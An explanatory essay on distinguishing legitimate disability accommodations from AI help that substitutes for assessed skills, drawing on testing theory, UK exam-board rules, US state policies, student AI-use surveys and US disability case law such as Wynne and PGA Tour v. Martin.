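# When AI help is a legitimate accommodation and when it undermines assessment

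## What an accommodation is and what an assessment measures

An accommodation is a change in how a student takes part in learning or assessment that removes a barrier without changing what the assessment measures. Older examples include extra time, large print and a person who reads the questions aloud. Students with disabilities have a legal right to such changes in the United States, the United Kingdom and other countries. Many of them now get similar help from AI, which can read to them, take dictation, correct, translate, summarise and write. Some of this help removes an obstacle that has little to do with the subject, but some of it does the assignment for the student. Teachers, testing specialists, lawyers and students disagree about where the boundary lies.

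Take a first-year university student with dyslexia who has to write a 2,000-word history essay on why serfdom declined in England. The student followed the lectures well, but reads slowly and spells badly. On the student's laptop are a text reader, a dictation program and a chatbot. Between them they can give eight kinds of help, listed here in rising order of how much of the work passes from the student to the software:

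1. Reading text aloud: the set articles, and later the student's own draft.
2. Typing exactly what the student dictates.
3. Correcting spelling and grammar, and leaving the sentences otherwise alone.
4. Translating, for instance a passage by a French historian, or a classmate's Polish notes into English.
5. Summarising or simplifying sources, so that a thirty-page article becomes one page.
6. Turning the student's notes into an outline.
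7. Rewriting the student's draft, with the same points in different sentences.
8. Supplying the argument.

The order is rough (in a language course, translation would sit near the bottom of the list). The text reader can give only the first kind of help and the dictation program only the second. These function-limited tools cannot compose text or answer questions. A chatbot can give nearly every kind of help on the list, and a student who has asked it to fix the spelling can ask it for an argument by typing one more line.

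### What the essay measures

Testing specialists use the word "construct" for the knowledge or skill that an assessment is meant to measure. An irrelevant barrier is a demand of the task that affects the score without being part of the construct, such as reading speed in a physics test. *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Lovett, 2023), a training module by a psychologist at Teachers College, Columbia University, makes the same distinction, using the terms target skills and access skills. In an exam on the theory of testing, the target skills include calculating a standard error of measurement. The access skills include seeing the questions, paying attention for the whole session and filling in circles with a pencil without going over the lines. A student who knows the theory perfectly well can still fail because of trouble filling in the circles.

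Suppose a history department wants to assess whether first-year students can use evidence to build an argument about the past. Slow reading and poor spelling are irrelevant barriers because they lower a dyslexic student's mark for reasons unrelated to that skill. An accommodation removes these barriers, which should make the mark more accurate. Lovett warns that the wrong accommodation adds a new source of error to the score.

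A modification, by contrast, changes what the course teaches or the assessment measures. Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association and two partner bodies, an accommodation keeps the original construct and yields scores comparable with everyone else's, while scores from a modified assessment may not be comparable. Letting the dyslexic student write from two sources when the rest of the class had to weigh six would be a modification. American schools treat the distinction strictly. *Assessment Accommodations* (Quanbeck, 2026), a presentation from the National Center on Educational Outcomes, advises caution with modifications in teaching and rules them out in standardised tests.

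Substitution is help that performs the construct, so the result measures the tool's skill instead of the student's. If a chatbot decides that the labour shortage after the Black Death mattered more than peasant resistance, and picks the evidence, a mark of 68 measures the chatbot's work. A teacher or school has usually agreed to a modification, but substitution can happen without anyone except the student knowing, and sometimes the student isn't fully aware of it either.

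Whether help is an accommodation or a substitution depends on the assessment as much as on the help. A text reader gives the first-year student access to the historians' arguments, and the student isn't marked on reading speed. In a test of whether a seven-year-old can turn printed words into sounds, the same software would do the task being tested. Spelling correction is harmless in the essay if the department gives no marks for spelling, but it would invalidate a French dictation, which tests spelling.

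Summaries are harder to classify. If the history department also wants to know whether a first-year can find the claim in a dense article and notice what the historian has left out, a chatbot's one-page summary does part of the assessed work. A chemistry student who uses a summary of a similar article as background for designing an experiment probably skips nothing that the chemistry department meant to mark. Even an argument supplied by a chatbot can be acceptable if a lecturer hands out its essay on serfdom and asks the class to critique it, because the essay is then part of the exam question.

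All of this assumes that somebody has defined the construct. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, a chapter in a standard handbook of educational measurement, concede that the construct is "a hidden component of significant ambiguity" in their own definition of an accessible test. One can accept the test developer's definition of the construct or ask whether it is too narrow. A university essay often has no developer in that sense, only a lecturer and a list of marking criteria.

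Lovett lists spelling, reading comprehension and written composition among the areas in which students commonly lack access skills. Treating these as access skills seems right for a biology exam, but in a history essay, composition might be half of what the lecturer is marking. Two history lecturers could disagree about this. One thinks the essay tests whether the student understands why serfdom declined, and that the prose is only a way to show that understanding. The other thinks that putting a case in order is the main thing a history degree teaches. The outline is an accommodation in the first lecturer's course, but in the second's it substitutes for the skill being assessed.

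The definitions are also hard to apply in practice. Lovett thinks the distinction between accommodation and modification is meaningful in theory, but uses "accommodation" for both because testers frequently do not know whether scores have stayed comparable. Finding out requires data, including data on whether the help raises scores more for the students who need it than for everyone else (a differential boost). Few lecturers setting an essay have such data.

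### How a student obtains an accommodation

In American public schools, students with disabilities get accommodations through a written plan. Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), the federal special-education law, a team that includes teachers writes an individualized education program, or IEP, for each eligible student. A student with a disability who does not need special education can get a plan under Section 504, a federal ban on disability discrimination. Government Technology reports that 7.5 million students received services under IDEA in the 2022–23 school year, nearly 15% of public school students. IEP teams already make decisions about technology. According to *K-12 Education Technology, Including AI* (2026), a policy paper from the National Center for Learning Disabilities, a team may decide that a student needs a computer, a tablet or a phone and its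 apps for all or part of the day.

At university, the student has to ask for accommodations. Harvard's *Reasonable Accommodations in higher education*, a guide for teaching staff, describes a typical American process. A disability coordinator discusses the request with the student and works out what would help, and the lecturer receives a letter listing the approved accommodations. If a student asks the lecturer for something that isn't in the letter, the lecturer should send the student back to the coordinator without granting or refusing the request. If the lecturer believes that an accommodation would remove essential parts of the course, the university reviews the question and decides. So a student who wants to use a chatbot for outlining, and whose letter mentions only extra time and a text reader, has to go back to the coordinator and explain why they need it.

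UK law calls an accommodation a "reasonable adjustment". Morgan (2026) explains in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind* that the Equality Act 2010 requires universities to consider disabled students before introducing a new rule, instead of waiting for complaints. At least one in five UK domestic students reports a disability.

The routes to accommodations work unevenly. Researchers for the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, surveyed 150 disabled students and found that 55% had learned about reasonable adjustments only after starting their course. More of them had first heard about support from friends or family (39%) than from university staff (33%). In the United States, Rodriguez and Thurlow report that the share of students with disabilities listed for test accommodations has ranged from 0.7% to 89.9%, depending on the state, grade and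 subject. Differences in need can hardly explain that range. Income seems to matter too. Lovett cites *New York Times* figures from 2019 showing that 5.8% of students had a Section 504 plan at schools in the top 1% by income, against 1.5% at schools in the bottom 1%.

A student whose only barrier is language usually has different rights from a disabled student. American schools must identify pupils who are still learning English and teach them the language until they are proficient. Those pupils can also get their own test accommodations, such as translated or bilingual questions. The status is meant to be temporary; Rodriguez and Thurlow cite estimates of three to seven years to reach academic English. University is different, because the Americans with Disabilities Act protects people with an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, and growing up speaking Polish is not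 an impairment. So the classmate with the Polish notes may find the set articles as slow to read as the dyslexic student does, but have no coordinator to ask. The help the classmate may use depends on the rules for the whole class.

### How many students use AI

Nearly all undergraduates use AI, at least in British universities. The fullest recent figures come from *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), which reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a UK think tank. It found that 95% used AI in at least one way, up from 92% a year earlier and 66% in 2024, and that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work.

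Those headline numbers cover a lot of ground. The 95% includes anyone who used AI for any purpose, down to automatic captions on videos. Within it, 37% used tools that edit their writing, 31% used translation or language support and 18% used speech-to-text. The 94% includes students who only asked a chatbot to explain a concept. Stephenson and Armstrong also asked which uses students considered acceptable, and the answers are more informative side by side:

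| Use in preparing assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggesting ideas for research | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring the student's thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text that the student then edits | 25% | 23% |
| Putting AI-generated text straight into the work | 12% | 15% |

The margin of error is about three points, so most of the gaps between the columns mean little. The differences between rows are clearer, with students' approval falling in roughly the order of the eight kinds of help, most steeply between structuring thoughts and generating text. Fewer than two-thirds approve of using AI even to explain a concept, which a tutor would do for free. The share who paste in AI text unedited is small, but higher than the 3% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

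Surveys elsewhere give similar or lower figures, depending on the surveyor and the question. The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) surveyed 27,284 students and 18,114 staff across 35 countries. The College Fix's *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI* (2026) reports that almost 90% of those students use AI in their learning and that most students sit tests without knowing whether AI is permitted. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that up to 84% of American high school students used AI for schoolwork by mid-2025. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit, found that 86% of students had used AI in the 2024–25 school year but only 50% had used it for school-related reasons.

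Figures for students with disabilities are fewer and less reliable. The Educating All Learners Alliance's *Prioritizing Students with Disabilities in AI Policy* (2026) cites CDT polling in which 73% of American students with disabilities used AI for school tasks, against 63% of their peers. Neither figure fits CDT's own 50% for all students, unless the questions differed or the 73% and 63% leave out students who use no AI. The ten-point gap is probably a better guide than either percentage. According to K-12 Dive, the polling ran from June to August 2025 and included 394 students with an IEP or a Section 504 plan, which gives the 73% a margin of error of four or five points.

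How disabled students use the tools is even less clear. *Disabled students' use of generative AI in Higher Education* draws on 124 valid responses from disabled students, and its researchers knew of no earlier empirical work on the question. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) asked 279 people who had recently taken a course whether they had used AI to help them learn, and 53% had. People with and without disabilities described using it to summarise text and understand academic material, but those with disabilities did so more often.

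Together, the British figures suggest that in a seminar of 25, perhaps five students report a disability and about 24 use AI, with the dyslexic student in both groups. Most of the help on the list of eight goes to students who have no barrier that the law recognises, and any rule the lecturer writes has to work for them too.

### Five views

There is little dispute that a student writing the history essay may use the text reader but not a chatbot that supplies the argument. People disagree about the kinds of help in between and about who should decide which are allowed. Five views have serious defenders, and some people hold two or three of them.

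- Help is legitimate unless it supplies the skill being tested, so the department should state what the essay measures and let the student use tools for the rest.
- A school must justify refusing an accommodation, by showing, for instance, that it would fundamentally alter the course (the American test) or lower a genuine competence standard (the British one).
- Generative AI can be an assistive technology, as a screen reader is, and for a student who has the ideas and cannot get them into order it may be the tool that fits.
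- Some assessments must exclude generative AI, whoever asks for it, because a university that never sees its students work without it cannot vouch for what they know.
- Assessments should be redesigned so that fewer students need exceptions, for example by letting everyone in the class choose between a written essay and a recorded talk.

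## The view that help is legitimate unless it supplies the skill being tested

Testing specialists had to decide which help to allow long before students had chatbots. They concluded that help is legitimate unless it supplies the skill being tested. This view rests on the idea of validity. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself. A history essay might justify the conclusion that a student can argue from evidence but give an employer no reason to think that the student can spell.

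A score can mislead because the test misses part of the construct, the knowledge or skill it is meant to measure, as a history exam would if it asked only for dates. It can also mislead because irrelevant barriers affect some candidates' results. Specialists call the resulting differences in scores construct-irrelevant variance. In *The use of assistive technologies for assessment*, a report for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, Cadwallader and Tonin (2021) explain reasonable adjustments as a way to counteract that variance. They add that an adjustment must not lower the standard of performance the assessment requires.

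For a test developer, treating a disabled student fairly and measuring accurately are mostly the same job. The National Center on Educational Outcomes (NCEO), which advises American states on testing, lists both as aims of accommodations in its *Talking Points on Accessibility and Accommodations for Statewide Assessments*.

### Matching the help to the barrier

In practice the view comes down to four steps:

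1. Name the construct.
2. List the other skills that the task demands.
3. Match the student's impairment to one of those other skills.
4. Check that the help touches only that skill.

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the UK exam boards, sets the access rules for GCSEs, usually taken at 16, and A levels, usually taken at 18. One case in JCQ's *Access Arrangements and Reasonable Adjustments* (2025), the rulebook for schools, concerns an A-level Geography candidate with total colour blindness. The exam is meant to test geography, but candidates also have to tell colours apart to read a paper with coloured maps, and he can't. His school asks the exam board to let an invigilator write the names of the colours on the paper before the exam starts, which gives him information his classmates can already see.

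The fourth step identifies help that goes further. In another of JCQ's examples, a candidate with impaired vision asks a human reader whether a shape on a diagram has five sides and is a pentagon. The reader may say how many sides it has but may not confirm that it is a pentagon. The other candidates can see that the shape has five sides, but the question may test whether candidates know its name.

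Cadwallader and Tonin held interviews and small focus groups with a few dozen teachers, coordinators and students, and concluded that assistive technology sometimes removes one irrelevant barrier and introduces another. For example, a student who dictates has to compose aloud and then reread the text to find the software's mistakes, which could be hard for someone with dyslexia. The check in the fourth step therefore has to cover what the student must do to use the tool as well as what the tool does for them.

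Much of the view's appeal is that the same four steps apply whether the help comes from a classroom assistant, a reading pen or a chatbot, so a department doesn't need a theory of AI to follow them.

### Scribes and dictation in American tests

The strictest example comes from WIDA, a consortium of American states whose ACCESS test measures the English of pupils still learning the language. *Unique Accommodation*, a guidance document for schools from the Colorado Charter School Institute, explains how Colorado applies the scribe rule in the writing section. A pupil may dictate answers to a scribe or to software only if a neurological or orthopaedic impairment significantly limits or prevents the physical act of writing. The guidance excludes dyslexia and ADHD by name because they don't impede that act. It also excludes illegible handwriting and pupils who simply do better by dictating than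 by writing.

The reasoning follows the four steps closely. The writing section measures whether a pupil can produce written English, and moving a pencil or pressing keys is a separate skill. A scribe can therefore do the handwriting or typing for a pupil with cerebral palsy without supplying the skill being tested. Dyslexia, though, affects spelling and putting language into written form, which are close to what the section measures. The test is meant partly to detect when a pupil speaks English much better than they write it. Excluding dysgraphia, as the guidance also does, is harder to defend because the condition affects how some people form letters, although some of them could type instead.

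To approve a scribe, Colorado asks for a summary of a fine motor evaluation from the current school year and a timed sample of the pupil's unaided typing or writing. If a school provides a scribe without approval, the pupil loses the Writing score and therefore the Literacy and overall scores.

State policies on English and mathematics tests reflect the same concern with the skill being tested, though less consistently. NCEO's *Scribe* and *Speech-to-Text* summarise the 2023 policies and count the District of Columbia as a state. The figures below are for states that list the help as an accommodation, the most restricted tier of support.

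| Help and pupils | Reading and writing tests | Mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe, pupils with disabilities | 45 | 38 |
| Scribe, English learners | 4 | 10 |
| Speech-to-text, pupils with disabilities | 36 | 32 |
| Speech-to-text, English learners | 0 | 5 |

For pupils with disabilities, the counts appear to contradict the view, with more states listing help where writing is the skill being tested. Much of the difference for scribes comes from how states classify the help. California and Hawaii, for example, reserve a scribe for pupils with disabilities in the extended essay, but in mathematics they offer one as a "designated feature" to any pupil for whom an adult has identified a need. For English learners, fewer states list either kind of help as an accommodation in English than in mathematics, as the view predicts. But the table understates how many states allow them a scribe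 in English tests, because another 11 offer one as a designated feature that English learners can use (13 do so in mathematics), although some, like California, exclude the extended essay.

Alaska accepts spoken answers in mathematics and science but not in English. Arizona bars adult scribes from the writing part of its English test. Alabama allows them there, but only as a last resort for pupils with a severe physical disability or injury. The scribe types the pupil's answer without capitals or punctuation, and the pupil then says where to add them and spells each key word the first time it comes up.

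Scribe rules differ most sharply between subjects in Colorado's state tests. In mathematics, a pupil can have a scribe because of a disability that severely limits putting thoughts into writing, and the scribe may supply correct spelling and punctuation. In English, the pupil needs a motor impairment, and the scribe may spell correctly but may add only the punctuation that the pupil dictates. So in English a pupil who can't hold a pencil gets help with spelling, while a dyslexic pupil without a motor impairment, who may find spelling hardest of all, gets no scribe. Colorado gives the pupil with the scribe too much help if the test is meant to measure spelling, and has a weaker case for refusing the dyslexic pupil if it isn't.

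States disagree about dictation software too. Arkansas recommends it for pupils whose motor disabilities prevent them from writing independently. Connecticut, Delaware, Hawaii, Idaho, Indiana and Iowa name dyslexia as a reason to use it, and Hawaii and Idaho add that it is the only way many of these pupils can show their skill in composition. A dyslexic twelve-year-old could therefore dictate an essay in Connecticut but probably not in Arkansas.

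Colorado requires schools to switch off any read-aloud function in the dictation software during the English test, presumably because hearing the passages would spare students some of the reading. The British exam boards have a more detailed position on reading aloud.

### Readers and dictation in British exams

JCQ allows a human reader in most papers, including English Literature, because examiners assess a candidate's response to the text and not the reading of it. Where a paper or section tests reading, as in GCSE English Language, JCQ bars human readers but allows computer readers. *Reasonable Adjustments 2025-2026* (2025), from the exam board Pearson, applies the same rules to Functional Skills, a set of practical qualifications in English, maths and digital skills. Pearson also allows a bilingual dictionary in the Reading paper but not in the Writing paper.

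JCQ treats software differently from a human reader because it allows the candidate to meet the reading standards "independently". That isn't a strong argument. JCQ explains that a person reading French aloud in a French reading paper would turn it into a listening test, but a computer reading it aloud surely does the same. One could reply that a human reader's stress and phrasing give away some of the meaning, but modern synthetic voices also phrase sentences quite naturally.

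The rule also disadvantages some candidates. JCQ describes a deaf candidate who relies on lip-reading and so cannot use a computer reader. She can have a human reader in her other exams, but in a reading paper she gets 50% extra time and reads aloud to herself.

JCQ allows readers and reading software to do very little beyond reading. A computer reader must not "decode or interpret" the paper, and the school must make sure the computer has no other software that might help. A human reader may not explain a question either. In one example, an autistic candidate asks what a question means, and the reader can only read it again. This is arguably stricter than the four steps require, since understanding the wording of a question in a biology exam isn't a biology skill. But an explanation can easily give away part of the answer, and a chatbot acting as the reader would explain at length.

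JCQ treats writing differently because it can separate the marks for spelling, punctuation and grammar from the rest. A candidate approved for a scribe may instead use speech recognition, or a word processor with the spellcheck on, if that is how they normally work at school. This applies even in GCSE History, where some marks go to spelling, punctuation and grammar. A candidate who uses the spellcheck loses access to those marks, and one who dictates can earn them only by dictating the spelling or punctuation too. The rules are stricter in foreign-language exams, where JCQ bans spellcheckers and predictive text, and a candidate with a scribe has to dictate every word letter by letter. A scribe may not perform tasks that belong to the assessment objectives, the published list of what the qualification tests, in any subject.

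Whether a tool is allowed also depends on the software. Devon County Council advises schools that Dragon, DocsPlus and Read&Write can meet JCQ's conditions. Google Voice Typing, Microsoft Dictate and Siri typically don't unless the school restricts them, because they can need an internet connection or a personal login. Demand for such tools was rising even before generative AI. Cadwallader and Tonin report that 22,115 students used the electronic question papers that usually go with assistive technology in 2019, up from 9,870 in 2015. They also found that some teachers didn't know what the rules allowed.

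JCQ (2026) amended the rulebook in March 2026, with immediate effect, but did not change the rules on readers, scribes and speech recognition. Schools no longer have to try and exhaust supervised rest breaks before applying for extra time for a candidate whose impairment isn't a learning difficulty, but they should consider them first. JCQ also clarified when a candidate needs one-to-one invigilation and gave examples of evidence to support extra time.

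The amendment most relevant to this view removed wording about arrangements that prepare candidates for the workplace. JCQ explained that schools have to remove barriers in the assessment so that candidates can show what they know. Whether dictation distorts a history mark doesn't depend on whether an employer would allow it. According to *JCQ Updates AARA 2025/26*, an article by the training company Education Elephant, JCQ won't issue a new edition for 2026–27. JCQ (2026) has invited bids for a review of 16 access documents, with new regulations due for 2028–29.

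### The history essay under two constructs

The same steps apply to the student with dyslexia who is writing the essay on serfdom. The student's impairment affects reading speed and spelling. Suppose first that the department wants to assess historical argument, meaning the use of evidence to support a claim about the past, and then that it also wants to assess written expression and has said so.

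| Help | Historical argument only | Historical argument and written expression |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text aloud | Accommodation | Accommodation |
| Typing exact dictation | Accommodation | Accommodation, if the student dictates any punctuation that earns marks |
| Correcting spelling and grammar | Accommodation | Substitution for whichever of these earns marks |
| Translating a source | Outside the construct, but unrelated to dyslexia | The same |
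| Summarising sources | Substitution if the student has to weigh the sources | The same |
| Making an outline from notes | Accommodation only if the notes already connect the points | Substitution |
| Rewriting a draft | Accommodation only if every claim and link survives unchanged | Substitution |
| Supplying the argument | Substitution | Substitution |

The choice of construct doesn't change the verdict on the help at either end of the list. Adding written expression to the construct matters most for spelling correction, outlining and rewriting, which are the kinds of help a chatbot gives most readily.

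The third and fourth steps answer separate questions, as translation shows. An English student with dyslexia who can't read a French historian is held back by not knowing French, so the student has no claim to a translation as an accommodation. But a translation doesn't supply the skill being tested, so the lecturer could let the whole class use one. The fourth step is enough to decide what a whole class may use, and the third applies when a student asks for something the rest of the class isn't getting.

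On this view, a broader tool is hard to justify when a narrower one removes the barrier. A summary isn't a legitimate accommodation for a slow reader who has to weigh the sources, because a text reader and a later deadline would deal with the slow reading and leave the weighing to the student. JCQ follows a similar logic when it tells schools to prefer a word processor with the spellcheck off to a scribe, if the candidate can manage with it.

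Help with outlining and rewriting is hard to classify even if nobody marks the prose. Suppose a student's notes list the fall in population after 1348, the wage controls of 1351, the revolt of 1381 and the lords who leased out their land. If a chatbot sorts these under "economic causes" and "resistance", it makes a historical judgment about how they relate. Rewriting can do the same. A draft might read "The plague cut the population. Lords leased out their land." If the software changes this to "Because the plague cut the population, lords had to lease out their land", it adds a causal claim that wasn't in the draft. The student may well have meant it, but the lecturer can't tell.

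### Courses that never state a construct

The main objection to the view is that it assumes somebody has decided which skills are being tested, a problem the two history lecturers raised by disagreeing about outlines. Exam boards publish assessment objectives and mark schemes, but in many university courses nobody states which skills an essay measures. JCQ's method of withholding the spelling marks can't be applied if no one has decided how many marks spelling is worth.

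Writing is also hard to divide into separate skills. An essay requires spelling, sentence structure, organisation and reasoning, and people often find out what they think by trying to write it down. If so, a tool can't organise a student's essay without also doing some of the reasoning. The American policies suggest that careful definitions don't fully solve this problem. Arkansas and Connecticut both test writing, with professional test developers and published rules, but they disagree on whether a dyslexic pupil should dictate.

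Defenders of the view reply that if an assignment doesn't state which skills it tests, the lecturer should state them. If a lecturer can't say whether spelling counts, the marks are already unreliable, including for students who use no tools. Often the lecturer could fix this with a few sentences in the assignment, explaining that the essay assesses the choice and use of evidence and the order of the argument, and that markers ignore spelling and consider grammar only where it obscures the meaning. That settles whether the whole class may use tools for reading aloud, dictation and spelling correction, without anyone having to disclose a disability. The disability coordinator can also see which requests are easy to approve.

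The reply is convincing for the help near the top of the table, but less so for outlines and rewriting. Writing "the order of the argument" into the assignment rules out an outline from a chatbot, but leaves open whether a tutor or chatbot may ask the student which point comes next. Lecturers would still have to judge such cases, though the range of disputed cases would be much smaller than before.

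The four steps also take the construct as given, and stating it can make this problem worse. Functional Skills English defines reading as the "independent" understanding of written language, and that one word is enough to exclude a human reader. A history department that disliked dictation could write "unaided composition" into its criteria, and the procedure would then classify dictation as substitution. The procedure can't show whether a history degree needs to assess unaided composition or whether the department is only used to assessing it. A student who loses an accommodation because of that phrase has good reason to ask the department to justify it.

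## The view that a school must justify refusing an accommodation

In the United States and the United Kingdom, a university that refuses a disabled student a reasonable change usually needs a reason that the law recognises, for instance that the change would fundamentally alter the course. Disability-rights advocates build on these laws to argue that when it is unclear whether some help is an accommodation or a substitute for the student's own work, the university should have to show that the help goes too far, because it wrote the assignment and the marking criteria.

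The disability-rights view differs from the testing specialists' view when nobody has stated what an essay measures. Under the specialists' four steps, a request to use a chatbot for outlining cannot be decided until somebody states it. On the disability-rights view, a department that has never said what the essay measures has no good reason to refuse.

### American law

The Great Lakes ADA Center explains that the laws that apply to an American university depend on whether it is public or private and whether it takes federal money. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 applies to every institution that takes federal money. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state universities, and Title III covers private ones, with an exception for religious schools. Most universities are subject to both laws, and under both, refusing a reasonable accommodation is a form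 of discrimination.

The rule closest to the history essay is *Academic adjustments*, a federal regulation under Section 504. A university must modify academic requirements that discriminate against a disabled student, but it may keep any requirement that it can demonstrate to be essential to the instruction. The word "demonstrate" puts the burden on the university. The official commentary, *Appendix A to 34 CFR Part 104*, explains that universities don't have to waive requirements but do have to adapt them for individual students, for example by letting a deaf student substitute one course for another. A university also doesn't have to supply devices or services "of a personal nature", such as a reader for private study. So it probably doesn't have to pay for a student's chatbot subscription, but this doesn't settle whether it may forbid the student to use one.

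*28 CFR Part 36* (2010), as amended through 2016, has a separate rule for exams. A private body must choose and run an exam so that the results reflect a disabled candidate's aptitude, achievement or "whatever other factor the examination purports to measure", rather than impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, except where the exam purports to measure those skills. A tremor shouldn't lower a candidate's mark in a law exam, but it can in a typing test. The rule puts into law what testing specialists call a construct, meaning whatever a test is meant to measure, and the word "purports" lets the examiner choose the construct, at least to begin with.

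The exam rule probably doesn't cover the history essay. The Justice Department's guidance, *Testing Accommodations*, applies to exams for admission, licensing, certification or credentialing, and *28 CFR Part 36, Appendix C* (1991) gives the bar exam and the SAT as examples. The department's commentary in *28 CFR Part 35* (2010) extends the duty to public bodies. A first-year essay is ordinary coursework and falls more naturally under the general duties in Section 504 and the ADA. Dyslexia also fits awkwardly into the rule's list of sensory, manual and speaking skills.

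### Davis, Wynne and Guckenberger

Macfarlane (2025), in the law journal article *The Higher Education Accommodation Mistake*, traces the limit on a university's duty to accommodate to *Southeastern Community College v. Davis*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1979. Frances Davis, who was deaf, applied to a nursing programme. She asked for a teacher to supervise her while she was with patients, and to skip some required courses, since not every nursing job involves every task the courses cover. The college turned her down and the Court sided with the college, reasoning that with those changes she would not receive "even a rough equivalent" of normal training, and that she was asking for a "fundamental alteration" in the programme when the regulations required only modifications. The Court accepted the staff's account of what the programme was for, and disregarded Davis's evidence that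 she could work as a nurse in industry or perhaps a doctor's office.

In a qualification that matters for AI, the Court conceded in *Davis* that a refusal could amount to discrimination if a college insisted on its past requirements despite advances in technology that would help disabled people qualify. A deaf nursing student today could read live captions of what a patient says, an option Davis did not have. The Court restated the limit in *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), saying that bodies that receive federal money may have to make reasonable modifications, but not fundamental or substantial ones.

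Neither case settled how closely a judge should examine a university's claim that something is fundamental. The most influential answer came from *Wynne v. Tufts University School of Medicine*. Steven Wynne failed eight of his fifteen first-year courses at Tufts. The school let him repeat the year, and that summer he was diagnosed with a learning disability that affected how he answered multiple-choice questions. He passed most of the courses he retook but failed one for the third time, and Tufts dismissed him in 1985. Wynne argued that the school should have tested him in another format.

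In 1991 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a university must show that its officials considered the alternatives, including their feasibility, cost and effect on the programme. It must also show that they came to a "rationally justifiable" conclusion that every alternative would lower academic standards or require a substantial change to the programme. If undisputed facts establish both points and nothing suggests bad faith, the university wins without a trial.

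Tufts failed that test at first because the three paragraphs it submitted from the dean didn't mention alternatives or identify who had made the decision. The judges sent the case back, Tufts produced a fuller record, and in 1992 it won. Wynne had evidence that at least one other medical school and a national testing service sometimes let dyslexic students take multiple-choice exams orally. The judges said it wasn't their job to decide whether a medical school was "right" or "wrong" about its own programme.

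*Guckenberger v. Boston University* shows what the test means in practice. The university used to let some students with learning disabilities take other courses in place of the required foreign language. In 1995 its provost, Jon Westling, stopped this without consulting any experts on learning disabilities or asking any faculty why languages mattered. Around the same time he was giving speeches about a student he called "Somnolent Samantha", who had given him a letter demanding accommodations, but he admitted at trial that she didn't exist.

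In 1997 the judge ruled that the ban was discriminatory because it relied a good deal on stereotypes and nobody had made a reasoned academic judgment. She gave the university thirty days to propose a proper procedure. An existing faculty committee of eleven then met seven times, heard from five students at one of them, and wrote an eight-page report. One member observed that someone who reads French would notice that Madame Bovary dies in the imperfect tense. The committee concluded that the language requirement was fundamental to a liberal arts degree and that no student should be exempt.

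The students objected that most other universities either had no such requirement or allowed substitutions, and that only about 15 of the university's 26,000 students would need a substitution each semester. In 1998 the judge ruled for the university. She declined to take a "head-count of other universities" and asked only whether this university had reached a rationally justifiable conclusion after real deliberation.

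### Martin and the golf cart

The Supreme Court took a different approach in *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001). Casey Martin, a disabled professional golfer, wanted to use a cart at tournaments where the PGA Tour required players to walk. The Tour argued that nobody could make it change any playing rule at its top competitions.

The Court said a change could fundamentally alter a tournament in two ways. It might alter something so essential that it would be unacceptable even if every player benefited, as doubling the width of the hole would. Or it might give the disabled player an unfair advantage. The justices then examined the walking rule for themselves and found it "at best peripheral". The Tour defended the rule as a way to tire the players, but Martin got more tired with a cart than his competitors did on foot. If the Court had accepted the Tour's account of what was essential, the Tour could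 have exempted itself from the ADA by calling every rule essential.

*Martin*'s two questions apply to the chatbot outline. Suppose every student in the class could have a chatbot turn their notes into an outline. If the lecturer would then see no point in setting the essay, the outline alters something essential. If the lecturer would still set it, the remaining question is whether the dyslexic student gains an unfair advantage. An unfair advantage is hard to argue when classmates use chatbots the same way, as many of the undergraduates in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey did.

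### Should judges defer to universities?

Macfarlane thinks that courts should drop the *Wynne* test and treat universities as the Supreme Court treated the PGA Tour in *Martin*. Much of her argument concerns where the test came from. The First Circuit relied on a 1987 Supreme Court case, *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline*, about a teacher with tuberculosis. The Court advised deference in that case to the medical judgments of public health officials, but the defendant was a school board. The First Circuit also took from *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985) the principle that judges should show "great respect" for a faculty's professional judgment. But Ewing had challenged his dismissal under the constitutional guarantee of due process, and the Court's reasons concerned the limits of that guarantee and the academic freedom of state institutions. Wynne sued a private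 medical school under a law against discrimination.

Her sharpest criticism is that the First Circuit modelled its procedure on qualified immunity, the doctrine that shields officials such as police officers from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Neither side had suggested doing so. Qualified immunity exists to protect individuals from personal liability, which university staff don't face when a student sues over an accommodation. A judge in a police case can also compare the officer's conduct with earlier rulings, whereas under *Wynne* the judge mostly compares the university's decision with the university's own account of what is essential.

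Macfarlane adds that neither Section 504 nor the ADA contains a more lenient rule for universities. In 1979 another federal appeals court refused to defer to New York City's school board, which wanted to separate children who carried hepatitis B. The court reasoned that a defendant in a discrimination case has to prove its justification. In *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that schoolchildren suing over disability discrimination don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than other plaintiffs. That decision supports Macfarlane's argument only indirectly, because it was about whether pupils must prove bad faith or gross misjudgment. The law firm Jackson Lewis points out that the Court did not decide what standard applies to all plaintiffs.

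Without deference, she argues, the judge in *Guckenberger* might have noticed that no committee member had a background in learning disabilities, that no student sat on the committee, and that its members still worked under Westling, by then the university's president. The judge might also have considered the practice of other universities. Avery LaBrecque, one of the students refused a substitution, left for another university and soon withdrew from it. Macfarlane also cites federal data on students who started university around 2011: 23% of those with a disability had a bachelor's degree by 2017, compared with 38% of those without one. She attributes part of the gap to inadequate accommodations, which is plausible, though the figures don't measure how large a part.

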